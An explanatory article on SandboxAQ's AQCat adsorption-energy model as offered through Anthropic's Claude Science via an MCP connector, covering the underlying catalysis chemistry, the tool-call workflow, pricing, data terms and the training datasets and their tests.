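# AQCat catalyst screening on Claude Science: how it works and what the evidence supports

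## What was announced, and the chemistry behind it

AQCat is a machine-learned model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to the surfaces of solid catalysts, materials that speed up chemical reactions and come out of them unchanged. SandboxAQ, a company in Palo Alto, California, developed it. On 19 August SandboxAQ (2026) announced that the model was generally available on Claude Science, a research application from the AI company Anthropic. A chemist can now ask in plain English how strongly nitrogen binds to a given iron surface, for example. Anthropic's language model Claude turns the question into a request, AQCat runs the calculation, and Claude returns the result.

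SandboxAQ claims accuracy approaching that of density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energies of materials, at up to 20,000 times the speed. Without writing code, teams can rank thousands of candidate materials first and spend their modelling and laboratory budgets on the best. The company says conventional laboratory methods typically test fewer than 100 a week. It also says that AQCat accounts for magnetism, which many fast models ignore, and that this brings cheap magnetic metals such as iron, cobalt and nickel within practical reach. It lists green hydrogen, aviation fuel, fertilizer and plastics recycling as uses. SandboxAQ gave no error figure in the release and did not say what hardware or calculation it used to measure the speedup.

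Two people from outside the company endorse the product in the release. Joe Gauthier, an assistant professor of chemical engineering at Texas Tech University, says that the number of surfaces a group can evaluate is a key bottleneck in catalysis research, and that getting DFT-quality energies faster "changes the scale of questions my group can ask". He adds that a plain-language interface makes it easier for students and collaborators to take part. He reports no results from the tool. In *AQCat25*, the preprint on AQCat's training data, Allam, Wander and Singh (2025) thank a Joseph Gauthier and six others for "valuable discussions, code reviews, and feedback". Five of those seven later appear among the 19 authors SandboxAQ lists for the journal version, but Gauthier does not, so he seems to be an informed colleague with some history with the work. Geoff Ling, founding director of the biotechnology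 office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, praises SandboxAQ's tools in Claude in general terms for reducing uncertainty in both materials science and drug discovery, but does not address AQCat's accuracy.

### The company and the road to August

Alphabet, Google's parent, spun off SandboxAQ in 2022 (Gormley, 2026, *SandboxAQ Wants to Make Its Models Easier to Use–Via Claude*). Jack Hidary is its chief executive, and its investors include Google, Eric Schmidt and funds that T. Rowe Price advises. The company works on materials, drug discovery, navigation, cybersecurity and finance. On 17 June, SandboxAQ (2026) announced a definitive agreement with the US Department of Commerce for a $500 million award from the department's semiconductor research programme. It calls its products "large quantitative models", its own term for AI models that learn from scientific data and equations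 instead of text.

SandboxAQ released the data behind AQCat on 10 September 2025, eleven months before the August announcement. Its *AQCat25, A Dataset of 11 Million Industrially Relevant Catalytic Energies* (2025) described a collection of DFT results covering 40,000 catalytic systems. By October, when Allam and colleagues posted their preprint, the dataset had grown to 13.5 million calculations on about 47,000 systems. The company released the trained models on 27 October as AQCat25-EV2, free for academic use. Its blog post that day, *Introducing our AQCat25-EV2 Models for AI-Accelerated Catalysis Discovery* (2025), gave the factor of 20,000 as the extra throughput that AI models "promise" on top of DFT. The post estimated that DFT could already multiply laboratory throughput by perhaps 10 to 100. It put laboratory screening at two to 30 candidates a week, well below the ceiling of 100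 that the company gave in August.

The full, peer-reviewed paper by Allam, Wander and colleagues (2026) then appeared in *npj Computational Materials*, a Nature Portfolio journal. SandboxAQ's publication list gives its date as 27 April. The company published a post, *AQCat25 Brings Spin-Aware Foundation Models to Real-World Catalysts* (2026), three days later, but did not issue a press release about the paper until 16 June.

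Publication therefore preceded the first access through Claude. On 18 May SandboxAQ (2026) announced that users could reach AQCat from Claude, and invited those interested to join a waitlist. An early version of its documentation limited access to enterprise customers. In May the company promised "gold-standard accuracy", but by August it claimed accuracy "approaching" the most trusted methods, which is more defensible. Its claims about speed also vary. On its product page, *AQCat Adsorption Spin*, SandboxAQ offers energies "in seconds instead of days", while in the later index of its documentation it promises results in minutes. The difference matters little for one surface, but ten thousand surfaces, run one after another, would take under three hours at a second each and about a week at a minute each.

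General availability in August changed who could use the model and how. Anyone can now sign up through Claude Science, the company's own website or Amazon's AWS Marketplace, and pay per calculation. The documentation names AQCat25-EV2 as the potential that powers the tool. Academic groups had been able to download that family of models since the previous October, but they needed someone who could write the code to run them.

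### What a catalyst surface does

An atom at the surface of a crystal has fewer neighbours than one inside, so it has spare bonding capacity. When a molecule from a gas or liquid reaches the surface, it can stick, and its own bonds weaken or break as new ones form with the surface. The fragments move about and combine with others into a product, which then leaves, freeing the site for the next molecule. Chemists call whatever is stuck to the surface the adsorbate.

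Even a reaction that releases energy overall must usually first pass through a high-energy arrangement called the transition state, in which old bonds are partly broken and new ones only partly formed. SandboxAQ's post on the dataset gives the example of a water molecule losing a hydrogen atom. The molecule needs energy, usually from heat, to reach the transition state before it can drop to its final energy. The catalyst's surface offers a route with a lower-energy transition state, so the same heat gets far more molecules past it each second.

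Making ammonia, the starting point for nitrogen fertilizer, illustrates what this requires of a surface. The two atoms of a nitrogen molecule share one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. The molecule hardly ever splits on a metal that binds nitrogen weakly, while on one that binds it very strongly, it splits readily but the pieces stay attached, covering the surface and blocking the sites. The best catalyst binds nitrogen with intermediate strength. This is the Sabatier principle, named after the French chemist Paul Sabatier, who worked on catalysis in the early twentieth century. A plot of many metals' activity against how strongly they bind a key fragment rises to a peak and then falls, so chemists call it a volcano plot.

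Chemists can use a volcano plot to decide where to look for new catalysts. Allam and colleagues mention cases in which calculations of this kind led to new catalysts that experiments then confirmed, including two-metal catalysts for ammonia synthesis in 2001. Molybdenum binds nitrogen too strongly and cobalt binds it too weakly, so a compound of the two should sit near the peak of the plot, and it did.

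Binding strength is informative about speed because of an empirical regularity, the Brønsted–Evans–Polanyi relation. Across similar surfaces, the energy barrier of a reaction step, E_a, changes roughly in a straight line with the energy ΔE which that step releases or absorbs:

E_a ≈ α ΔE + β

The slope α usually lies between 0 and 1, and α and β must be fitted for each family of reactions. Since ΔE follows from how strongly the starting and final fragments bind, a chemist who knows a few binding energies can estimate barriers without the much harder work of computing each transition state. Even a surface with ideal binding may dissolve, clog with carbon, make the wrong product or cost too much. In the release, Aayush Singh, SandboxAQ's head of science for catalysis, who co-wrote the preprint, reasonably describes binding energy as the critical first calculation, which helps a chemist choose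 what to study next.

### Adsorption energy

The number that AQCat predicts is the adsorption energy, the change in energy when an adsorbate binds to a surface. Computational chemists model the surface as a slab, a thin slice of crystal a few atomic layers deep. They label the direction of the cut, the facet, with three digits such as (111), and the facet matters because different cuts through one metal expose different arrangements of atoms. The definition is a subtraction:

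E_ads = E(slab with adsorbate) − E(clean slab) − E(adsorbate reference)

Take made-up but realistic figures in electronvolts (eV), the usual unit of energy at this scale. Suppose that the slab with the molecule on it has an energy of −315.30 eV, the clean slab −300.00 eV and the free molecule −14.80 eV. Then

E_ads = −315.30 − (−300.00) − (−14.80) = −0.50 eV

The minus sign means that binding releases energy, and a more negative value means stronger binding. A second surface at −1.90 eV would hold the same molecule much more tightly, perhaps too tightly, and one at +0.20 eV would hardly hold it at all. A lone nitrogen atom is not a stable gas, so chemists commonly use half the energy of a nitrogen molecule as the reference instead. Two published adsorption energies are comparable only if both used the same reference.

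The example also shows why small errors matter in this calculation. The answer, half an electronvolt, is the difference between quantities hundreds of times larger. An error of 0.1% in the first term alone would be about 0.3 eV, more than half the answer. In practice much of the error cancels, because the same slab, computed with the same settings, appears on both sides of the subtraction. Allam and colleagues cite this cancellation to explain why earlier datasets gave usable adsorption energies despite somewhat coarse settings.

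Even a small remaining error can matter, because reaction rates depend exponentially on barriers. If an error of 0.1 eV carried over fully to a barrier, the predicted rate would be wrong by a factor of about 50 at room temperature and about 5 at 450 °C, a typical temperature for making ammonia. Usually only part of the error carries over, since α is less than 1. An error of 0.1 eV matters little when ranking surfaces that differ by a whole electronvolt, but it can reverse the order of the last few candidates near the top of the volcano.

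### What DFT computes, and why it is slow

The energies in that subtraction depend on how the electrons arrange themselves around the atomic nuclei. Quantum mechanics gives an exact equation for this, but because the electrons all repel one another, solving it becomes impractical beyond a few atoms. DFT rests on a proof that the electron density alone, meaning the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, determines the system's lowest energy. A program guesses a density, calculates the average field in which each electron would move, solves for the electrons one at a time in that field, and obtains a new density. It repeats the cycle until the density stops changing, then calculates the energy and the forces on the atoms.

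One part of the energy, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid each other, has no known exact formula. Researchers choose among approximations, called functionals, and the choice affects the result. SandboxAQ's term for DFT, the "gold standard", accurately describes what the field uses, but the method is approximate. "Near-DFT accuracy" means close agreement with DFT calculations, and a model that reproduced DFT perfectly would also reproduce its errors against experiment.

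Finding out how a molecule sits on a surface takes many DFT calculations. Each one gives the energy of only one fixed arrangement of atoms, and doubling the number of electrons makes it take roughly eight times as much computation. The program must relax the structure by computing the forces, moving every atom slightly along them, and repeating until the forces almost vanish, which may take hundreds of rounds. Relaxation finds only the nearest stable arrangement. A molecule can sit on top of one surface atom, bridge two or settle in the hollow between three, upright or lying flat, so a careful chemist repeats the relaxation from many starting positions and keeps the lowest energy, which is the result for just one adsorbate on one facet of one material.

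In its June release on the journal paper, SandboxAQ (2026) said the dataset took roughly 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). That averages about eight and a half GPU-hours for each of the 47,000 systems, though many received only a short calculation. In its post on the dataset, the company acknowledged that such computations can currently cost more than doing the experiment. Industrial catalysts are seldom simple, but according to Allam and colleagues, this expense has mostly limited DFT studies to simple reaction networks on idealized facets of materials with one or two elements.

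### Spin polarization

Every electron has a spin, which can point up or down. In most materials the two kinds balance, so a DFT program can save computation by calculating one electron density and assigning half of it to each spin. Iron, cobalt and nickel have more electrons of one spin than the other. In metallic iron the surplus is about two electrons per atom, and it makes the metal magnetic. A spin-polarized calculation treats the up and down electrons separately, so it has to solve for two densities instead of one. It often needs more cycles to do this, because several magnetic arrangements may lie close together in energy.

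Leaving spin out of a calculation affects the adsorption energy as well as the magnetism, because the spin imbalance shifts the energy levels of the metal electrons that bond with an adsorbate. For that reason, Allam and colleagues judge models trained on spin-free data unsuitable for ammonia synthesis and for the Fischer–Tropsch process, which makes liquid fuels from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Both processes rely on iron, cobalt or nickel. The large public datasets had mostly left out spin to save computing time, including Meta's Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20), which was used to train many catalysis models. SandboxAQ has a commercial interest in calling this a gap, but the physics is not in dispute, and the preprint draws on earlier work by other groups, including a 2024 paper in *Science* on how spin affects cobalt catalysts for ammonia. Measurements are still needed to determine whether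 the company has closed the gap.

### What a machine-learned potential replaces

A machine-learned potential is a neural network that takes the positions and chemical identities of atoms and predicts the energy of the structure and the force on each atom, without a quantum-mechanical calculation. SandboxAQ's *What Are Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the usual design, in which the network represents the structure as a graph with atoms as nodes and links between nearby atoms. The network passes information about distances and geometry along the links. After several rounds, each node holds a description of its surroundings, which the network uses to compute its predictions. Developers also build in the symmetries of physics, so that rotating or shifting the whole structure doesn't change the energy.

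Training adjusts the network's internal parameters until its energies and forces match those from DFT calculations already run on the same structures. SandboxAQ spent the 400,000 GPU-hours on running those calculations once, in advance, and each later prediction takes only a pass through the network. In a relaxation, the potential replaces DFT only in supplying the forces at each step. A person or program still has to choose the material and the facet, build the slab, place the adsorbate, try enough starting positions, and discard runs in which the molecule fell apart or drifted off.

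The idea is not unique to SandboxAQ. *Challenges and Opportunities of Pretrained Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials in Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2026), a review of ready-made models, describes them as a marked shift for the field, with the potential to match DFT's accuracy using far less computation. SandboxAQ itself writes that accuracy depends heavily on the quality and coverage of the training data. A network can interpolate well among structures like those in its training data, but may go badly wrong on a kind of surface or molecule that was missing, with no outward sign of the error. The company's case for AQCat rests on the coverage of its data, especially of magnetic metals.

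### Claude Science and the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which a coordinating AI agent searches literature and databases, writes and runs analysis code, and manages jobs on a laptop, a laboratory's own cluster or rented processors. The app keeps the code and conversation behind every figure, and a second agent checks for wrong citations and untraceable numbers. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, the app runs on the same Claude models that subscribers already have, not a new one. The app is still in beta, although SandboxAQ describes its own tool within the app as generally available.

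Claude Science focuses mainly on biology. Reuters reported its launch as part of Anthropic's life sciences and healthcare initiative, and the app comes prepared for fields including genomics, protein science and cheminformatics. Surface catalysis is not on Anthropic's list, so a chemist who wants it has to add it through a connector.

The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an AI application calls outside tools and data sources. Without a common standard, each pairing of an application with a tool needs its own software. Under MCP, the tool's owner runs a server that lists its tools and describes what each does and the inputs it needs. The application passes this list to the language model. When a user's question requires one of the tools, the model writes a structured request, and the server carries it out and returns the result to the conversation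 as text the model can read. SandboxAQ's documentation has instructions for using the connector with Claude Science, Claude Desktop, the claude.ai website, Claude Code and Antigravity.

The *SandboxAQ* entry in Anthropic's connector directory lists seven tools. One is AQCat, four belong to AQPotency (a drug-discovery model that SandboxAQ launched on the same day), and two check on a running job and fetch its results. Anthropic warns there that it does not control what developers offer and cannot verify that their tools will work as intended. The reviewing agent in Claude Science is unlikely to catch a wrong adsorption energy from AQCat, because the value can still be traced to its source. SandboxAQ is therefore responsible for the physics. Claude translates the chemist's question into the tool's inputs and the tool's output into an answer. If Claude picks the wrong facet or misreads the adsorbate,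 AQCat may return a sound energy for a surface that the chemist never asked about.

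## How a typed question becomes an adsorption energy

SandboxAQ's documentation gives a worked example of a request to find the lowest-energy configuration of a nitrogen molecule, N₂, on the (111) surface of a cobalt–nickel alloy. The example costs one dollar to run and suits the product because both metals are magnetic.

### From the question to the tool call

In SandboxAQ's example, Claude first picks the `aqcat` tool from the list that the company's server supplies. It then fills in three parameters, which make up the whole request: "Co-Ni" for the bulk composition, "*N2" for the adsorbate (the asterisk marks something attached to a surface) and [1,1,1] for the facet.

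SandboxAQ also summarizes the process in five steps, with its own server parsing the English. In the worked example, the client (the application in which Claude runs) does the parsing, as is normal under MCP. The server can therefore reject a badly formed request, but not a well-formed request for the wrong surface.

The three parameters also don't identify a specific crystal. "Co-Ni" gives no proportions, and the parameter's full name, `bulk_composition_contains`, suggests a search for crystals that contain both elements. An alloy with equal parts cobalt and nickel has a different surface from one with three parts cobalt to one part nickel, and may bind nitrogen differently. According to SandboxAQ's launch-day post, *How AQCat Models Magnetic Catalysts Other Tools Get Wrong* (2026), the automated workflow selects the bulk material. A chemist with a particular alloy in mind should therefore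 check which crystal the result is for.

A request like this one requires no coding, as SandboxAQ promises, but the company's promise of plain English needs more qualification. It recommends naming the tool and giving the composition, adsorbate and facet up front, partly because Claude sometimes answers from its own knowledge without calling AQCat. Someone who doesn't know what a facet is can still type a question, but then has to rely on Claude to choose one.

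Before running anything, the server validates the parameters and checks the user's login. SandboxAQ uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with Google" buttons, which lets a user authorize one company's application to use their account at another. SandboxAQ doesn't issue API keys, the long passwords that programs usually send to such services.

### Five placements and one answer

The calculation runs on SandboxAQ's GPUs. The software builds the slab, puts the nitrogen molecule on it in five placements, and relaxes each one with forces from AQCat25-EV2 until the structure settles or the run reaches its maximum number of steps. It then returns the lowest of the five final energies as the answer.

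The server returns the result to Claude as JSON, a text format made of labelled values. The result contains the binding energies, some metadata and, for each placement, a convergence flag showing whether the relaxation finished within its allotted steps. Claude then writes the reply to the chemist.

The flags matter for every placement, but SandboxAQ's sample prompt has the user ask only about the winning one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that four placements converge, the best of them at −0.60 eV, and a fifth runs out of steps at −0.55 eV. Relaxation moves downhill in energy, so with more steps the fifth might have finished below −0.60 eV. In that case, the answer would be wrong even though the winning placement had converged. It is better to ask how many placements converged, as in another prompt, for carbon monoxide on copper (110), in SandboxAQ's *Example Prompts*.

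The sample prompt's wording can also mislead. It asks for the "lowest-binding-energy configuration", meaning the one with the most negative energy and so the strongest binding. But many chemists and physicists quote binding energies as positive numbers, so the lowest would be the weakest. Asking for the "strongest-binding configuration" would be clearer.

Results also include an `is_spin_off` flag, which marks calculations that left out spin polarization. In one example, SandboxAQ has the user compute the adsorption energy of atomic nitrogen on iron (110) and platinum (111), report the flag for both, and ask Claude whether the two energies are comparable. The same question matters for any ranking that mixes magnetic and non-magnetic metals, because a difference between two entries might come partly from the change of method.

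Five placements is a small number, although SandboxAQ's launch-day post describes the workflow as placing the adsorbate "across many candidate sites". Using fewer starting positions increases the risk of missing the strongest binding. SandboxAQ used 50 per system in the test behind its accuracy figures. Meta's open-source FAIRChem software offers the same kind of search, and the sample code in its *AdsorbML walkthrough* uses 10 placements for demonstration, with a comment recommending 100 for practical work.

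### Connecting Claude Science

A user first needs a SandboxAQ account. According to SandboxAQ's *Connect your MCP client*, the user registers with an email address or a Google login, accepts the terms, adds a payment card and copies the server's web address. The user then finds SandboxAQ in the list of connectors in the settings of claude.ai or Claude Desktop, pastes in the address and signs in.

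Claude Science inherits its connectors from the user's Claude account, so a chemist has to use that address to make the connection in claude.ai or Claude Desktop first. On first launch, Claude Science requests permission to use and manage those connectors, and the user confirms that the SandboxAQ one is on. SandboxAQ advises turning off "Lazy load tools", which delays loading the tools' descriptions until Claude seems to need them. Claude Science inherits this setting too, so the user can change it only in the Claude account.

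AQCat also works outside Claude Science, the subject of the August release. The same server works in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, where the user adds it with one command and logs in through a browser. It also works in Google's Antigravity, though SandboxAQ warns of inconsistent tool calls there, and in other applications that support MCP over the web. Claude Science adds literature searches, analysis code and record-keeping around the calculation, but the adsorption energy comes through the same server in every application.

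By default, Claude asks the user to approve each call to a SandboxAQ tool. One prompt often triggers several calls, so SandboxAQ explains how to switch the setting to "Always Allow". But AQCat charges for each calculation, so switching also removes the user's simplest check on spending.

### What it costs

SandboxAQ charges $1.00 per relaxation unit (RU), which it defines as one complete adsorption workflow for a single combination of bulk material, facet and adsorbate. The price includes the computing. The nitrogen example is one RU, so each of its five relaxations costs 20 cents. In the company's copper example, ranking copper and three of its alloys by how strongly they bind carbon monoxide on the (111) facet costs $4. Because an RU covers a single bulk material, a chemist who wants three proportions of cobalt and nickel pays for three RUs.

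New users get $2,000 of credit, enough for about 2,000 RU. SandboxAQ says on its price page that billing starts when the credit runs out. According to the small print on its product page, the credit also expires 30 days after the user activates the trial, and card charges begin when the credit expires or runs out, whichever comes first. Someone who tries the tool, leaves it on "Always Allow" and uses it again six weeks later will therefore be paying. If an account's balance reaches zero, requests fail with an error.

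SandboxAQ has two tiers of service, one for individual customers and one for enterprise customers. The figures below come from its July 2026 price page. In August it kept both tiers and the one-dollar rate.

| | Individual | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Evaluation and prototyping | Production research, automated pipelines |
| Platform fee | None | $50,000 a year for each organization or department |
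| Request limit | 10 a minute | 100 a minute |
| Uptime | Best effort, no guarantee | "Commercially reasonable" commitments for hosted service |
| Model upgrades | Not guaranteed | Priority access |
| Where it runs | Shared service | Hosted, partner platform or the customer's own cloud |

Enterprise customers can negotiate volume prices. They also get a support desk. SandboxAQ's *Support Hours* lists it as open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays, with a first response within four hours if the service is completely inaccessible.

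Consider a screen of realistic size. A group wants to test 1,000 alloys, each on three facets, with two adsorbates:

1,000 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 RU, or $6,000

A first-time user who finished within 30 days could apply the credit and pay $4,000. A company on the enterprise tier that ran only this screen in a year would pay $56,000 at list prices, nearly all of it for the platform fee. The individual price is low by the standards of industrial research, and a university group could afford it for a promising project, but it is high enough to discourage repeating the whole screen to check the results.

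### How long a large screen takes

The time depends partly on whether one call to the tool can hold several RU, and the evidence is mixed. In the nitrogen example, Claude sends the adsorbate and the facet as lists with one entry each, and lists can normally hold more. SandboxAQ also mentions limits on the workload of each call, which would make little sense if every call were one RU. But in its examples, SandboxAQ tells users to make one call per facet when comparing three iron surfaces and one call per composition when ranking the copper alloys. It is therefore safer to plan for one RU per call.

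On that assumption, the 6,000 RU need 6,000 calls. Just submitting them takes 10 hours at the individual limit of 10 requests a minute, or one hour at the enterprise limit of 100. If a single call could cover all three facets and both adsorbates for an alloy, 1,000 calls would be enough, and an individual could submit them in under two hours.

The calculations may take longer than that, since SandboxAQ promises seconds in its marketing and minutes in its documentation. The seconds may refer to a single relaxation and the minutes to the full workflow of five relaxations, although SandboxAQ uses "in seconds" to describe the whole adsorption prediction. Running 6,000 RU one after another would take about 17 hours at ten seconds each, just over four days at one minute, and three weeks at five minutes. The actual time also depends on how many calculations SandboxAQ will run at once for one customer.

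Even the slowest of these compares well with laboratory testing, which would take at least ten weeks for 1,000 alloys at SandboxAQ's ceiling of 100 candidates a week. But laboratory tests would measure how well each alloy works as a catalyst, while AQCat would estimate only how strongly each alloy binds two adsorbates.

A screen of this size would need 6,000 approvals, too many for anyone to give one by one, so the user has to let Claude spend several thousand dollars unsupervised. A sensible group would first run twenty or thirty alloys, including some with known adsorption energies, and check both the parameters Claude sent and the results.

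### Where the calculation runs

For anyone who signs up for AQCat through Claude, "the entire compute lifecycle happens on SandboxAQ infrastructure", according to SandboxAQ's description of the server. SandboxAQ presents this as an advantage, since the customer has no GPUs to manage. Its product page also says that teams can run AQCat within infrastructure they already operate, "keeping every calculation inside their own environment", but this does not apply to people who sign up through Claude.

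The marketing claim does describe something the company sells. Enterprise customers with high security needs can separately negotiate to have the company install AQCat in their own virtual private cloud, a walled-off section of a commercial data centre, so that no data leaves it. The AWS Marketplace may offer another route. SandboxAQ's listing there, *AQCat*, includes direct predictions of energies and forces as well as the adsorption workflow. It is labelled "Deployed on AWS", which doesn't make clear whether the software runs in the buyer's AWS account or in SandboxAQ's.

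With the standard connector, Claude Science sends the request to SandboxAQ, which runs the adsorption calculation and returns only the result. A chemist might reasonably assume that the calculation runs locally, since Claude Science's own analysis jobs can run on local machines.

### What happens to the queries

Anthropic receives the conversation, because Claude has to read it, and SandboxAQ receives the tool call. Even the tool calls may be sensitive for a business, because a thousand requests naming alloys, facets and adsorbates would give a fair description of its research programme.

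Under SandboxAQ's *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 17 April 2026, the company collects users' prompts, the outputs they get back, details of their devices and their approximate location. It may use personal data to improve the service, develop new products and market to users. It says it deletes a user's data 14 days after the account ends, except where the law or its own compliance rules require otherwise. Anthropic's privacy policy governs any data Anthropic receives. People who use the service through an employer come under the employer's contract instead.

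A list of candidate alloys is not personal data, so for a company the contract matters more. The May 2026 version of SandboxAQ's *Master Customer Agreement* leaves the customer with all rights to its inputs and results. SandboxAQ may use both during the contract to provide the service. It may also keep "usage data" indefinitely and use it to improve its products, as long as nobody could reasonably trace the data to the customer. The agreement defines usage data as any information reflecting use of the product. Its examples are things like sessions and clicks, but the definition is broad enough that a firm with a secret alloy system should ask whether it includes the materials the firm searches for.

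Under the same contract, customers may not "publish benchmarks or performance information about any Product", even after the contract ends, which limits how much outsiders can learn about AQCat. A separate clause makes performance information from free trials confidential, and SandboxAQ's small print describes the 30-day credit period as a trial. A chemist could spend the $2,000 comparing AQCat with DFT on hundreds of surfaces and then need the company's permission to publish the results.

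Such clauses are fairly common in commercial software, but they are a poor fit for a scientific instrument, whose users normally expect to publish how well it worked. They also make it harder for anyone but the seller to provide evidence about the hosted service. SandboxAQ disclaims any warranty of accuracy, another common term, and limits its liability for trials to $50.

### Downloading the models instead

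Researchers can also test the model openly, because SandboxAQ publishes the AQCat25 dataset, the trained models and the training code for non-commercial use. In October 2025, it described the permitted use as academic, which is slightly narrower. Companies need separate terms from SandboxAQ to use these materials in their own product development.

The download costs nothing per calculation and keeps the work on the user's own machines. The model has 31 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, so a single modern GPU should be enough to run it. Users can also choose the number of placements and inspect every relaxed structure, but they have to do the setup and checking that the dollar pays for. Existing software helps with some of this. In FAIRChem's tutorial, one function call places the adsorbate and relaxes the structures with Meta's own model, but users still have to install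 the software, supply the slab and adapt the code to a different model.

The free models are probably the better choice for a large screen if a university group has a programmer and a GPU. The hosted tool makes more sense for a group with neither, or for a chemist who needs ten adsorption energies by the end of the day.

The benchmark ban is in a contract for hosted products, so it does not seem to cover the downloaded models, which have their own licence. Outsiders can therefore probably publish their own tests of those models, but the results would apply to the hosted tool only if both run the same trained model. AQCat25-EV2 is a family of models, and users of the hosted version cannot inspect its weights to see which one it runs.

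## The quantum calculations and the model trained on them

SandboxAQ offers four versions of AQCat25-EV2 for download. In its launch-day post, the company says it trained the version behind the hosted tool from scratch on two sets of DFT results at once, its own AQCat25 and 20 million examples from Meta's OC20. That description matches one version in SandboxAQ's *AQCat25 Models*, the one the company rates best for practical catalyst discovery. The errors that Allam and colleagues report for that version are therefore the best available guide to the hosted tool's accuracy.

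### OC20, the older dataset

OC20, described in *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges* (Chanussot, Das and colleagues, 2020), gives the model most of its breadth. The researchers picked stable crystals at random from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. They cut a random facet from each, put one of 82 small molecules or fragments at a random site, and relaxed the structure with DFT. They did this about 1.28 million times, covering 55 elements and their mixtures. Keeping the intermediate steps gave them about 265 million single points, each a DFT calculation on one fixed arrangement of atoms.

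Chanussot and colleagues said that their computational shortcuts, including the omission of spin polarization, were necessary to reach that scale. They also acknowledged that single adsorbates on idealized surfaces are a simplified version of catalysis.

### What AQCat25 adds

AQCat25 contains 13.5 million single-point calculations, about 5% as many as OC20. Allam and colleagues used the same functional as OC20 but turned on spin polarization whenever a system contained any of twelve elements: cerium, chromium, cobalt, copper, iron, manganese, molybdenum, nickel, osmium, ruthenium, tungsten or vanadium.

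AQCat25 uses spin only for systems that contain at least one of twelve elements, which is only a rough guide to magnetism. Copper, ruthenium and tungsten are not magnetic as pure metals, so for many of the "spin-on" systems the slower calculation with spin probably gives much the same answer as the one without it. The rule also misses some materials that the Materials Project lists as ferromagnetic (magnetic in the way iron is). These contain none of the twelve elements, so AQCat25 treats them without spin.

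The dataset includes six elements that OC20 does not: barium, cerium, fluorine, lanthanum, lithium and magnesium. In September 2025 SandboxAQ said that no catalysis dataset had ever included them. The preprint makes the more cautious claim that they are underrepresented in existing datasets.

The third change concerns numerical precision. A DFT program builds each electron's wave out of many simpler waves, and the plane-wave cutoff sets the finest ripple it may use. SandboxAQ raised the cutoff from OC20's 350 eV to 500 eV. The number of waves grows as the cutoff to the power 3/2, so this means about 70% more of them:

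(500 / 350)^(3/2) ≈ 1.7

The company also changed the smearing, a numerical blurring of which electron levels count as full, from 0.2 eV to 0.1 eV. How much the cutoff and smearing changes help depends on the material. Most errors from coarse settings cancel in an adsorption energy, but earlier checks cited in the preprint found that both settings needed improvement for the total energies of non-metals. So spin is the more important addition for an iron or nickel surface.

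Both datasets build the adsorbate reference from the same four gases: nitrogen, hydrogen, water and carbon monoxide. The reference energy for an oxygen atom is the energy of a water molecule minus that of a hydrogen molecule, whereas many chemists would use half the energy of an oxygen molecule. Forming water from hydrogen and oxygen releases about 2.5 eV per molecule, so oxygen adsorption energies are about 2.5 eV higher on this scale. An adsorption energy of −2.0 eV relative to oxygen gas becomes +0.5 eV, which could be mistaken for very weak binding. Anyone comparing the model's energies with published ones has to convert them to the same reference first.

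### How much variety the 13.5 million contain

About 1.6 million of the single points are for bare slabs. SandboxAQ needed these to calculate adsorption energies but did not train the network on them directly. Most of the rest are successive steps of relaxations, with an average of about 280 steps per system. Neighbouring steps are very similar. SandboxAQ's download page, *AQCat25 Dataset*, lists about 5,000 distinct materials.

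To test which kind of variety in the training data mattered, Allam and colleagues trained models on between 250 and 10,000 slabs and on different numbers of steps from each relaxation. Adding slabs clearly improved results up to about 4,000, with smaller gains after that. Dropping steps made little difference when there were many slabs, and improved the predicted forces when there were few, because the network overfitted less. They had relaxed four adsorbates on each slab to reduce the number of slab calculations. They now regard this as a poor choice and would use one adsorbate per slab, which would cover more surfaces with the same number of relaxations.

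The download page lists only the first release, about 11.1 million structures. SandboxAQ says on the page that it will add the rest, including a set that combines spin polarization with OC20's coarser settings. Until it does, outsiders cannot fully reproduce the training.

Like OC20, AQCat25 consists of clean, perfect facets. In their conference abstract *More Data or Better Data?*, Allam and Singh (2026) themselves list pristine facets at absolute zero among the limitations of such datasets. They describe a follow-up, AQCat26, with adsorbates of up to eight carbon atoms, but give no error figures.

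### Sampling structures far from equilibrium

Most steps of a relaxation lie near a comfortable arrangement. A network trained only on such structures may give poor forces when a molecule lands too close to the surface or starts to come apart. SandboxAQ therefore added structures with high energies and large forces:

| Training data | How SandboxAQ made it | Systems | Single points |
|---|---|---|---|
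| Relaxations | Moved atoms until the largest force fell below 0.03 eV/Å, or for 800 steps | 24,624 | 6,959,000 |
| Rattled structures | Displaced all the atoms, or only the adsorbate's, at random by typically 0.05 to 0.2 Å | 8,189 | 947,000 |
| Transition-state-like structures | Put half-broken molecules on new surfaces and relaxed them for five steps | 2,854 | 676,000 |
| Molecular dynamics | Let relaxed structures move at 900 K for 80 steps | 2,098 | 249,000 |
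| Spin on, OC20's coarser settings | Relaxed as in the first row | 4,831 | 863,000 |

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring metal atoms are about 2.5 Å apart. Molecular dynamics simulates how the atoms move with heat. At 2 femtoseconds a step, 80 steps cover 160 femtoseconds, which is long enough for the atoms to vibrate but too short for a reaction to finish.

To make the transition-state-like structures, Allam and colleagues took 20 molecules in mid-reaction from an earlier dataset, placed them on other surfaces, and relaxed them for five steps. Five steps will not find the true transition state on the new surface, so these structures provide training data on strained bonds but not on reaction barriers. The published errors also do not measure how well the model handles barriers, because the test sets contain only relaxations.

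### What the tests hold out

SandboxAQ reserved three sets of about 1,000 systems each for the final test. The first has new adsorbates on slabs used in training, the second has adsorbates used in training on new materials, and the third has new adsorbates on new materials. SandboxAQ chose the training settings using a separate validation set with the same structure but different held-out adsorbates. This design makes the test errors more informative than a random split would.

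A "new" material here has a crystal structure absent from the training data, though its mix of elements may have appeared in another crystal. SandboxAQ also did not hold out whole elements. *Enhanced Generalization through Atomic Embeddings and Cross-Element Parameterization* notes the same limitation in OC20, where every element in the validation set also occurs in training, and suggests testing on elements that are rare in the training data as a stricter check. The AQCat25 and OC20 tests therefore offer little reassurance to a group working with an element found in neither dataset.

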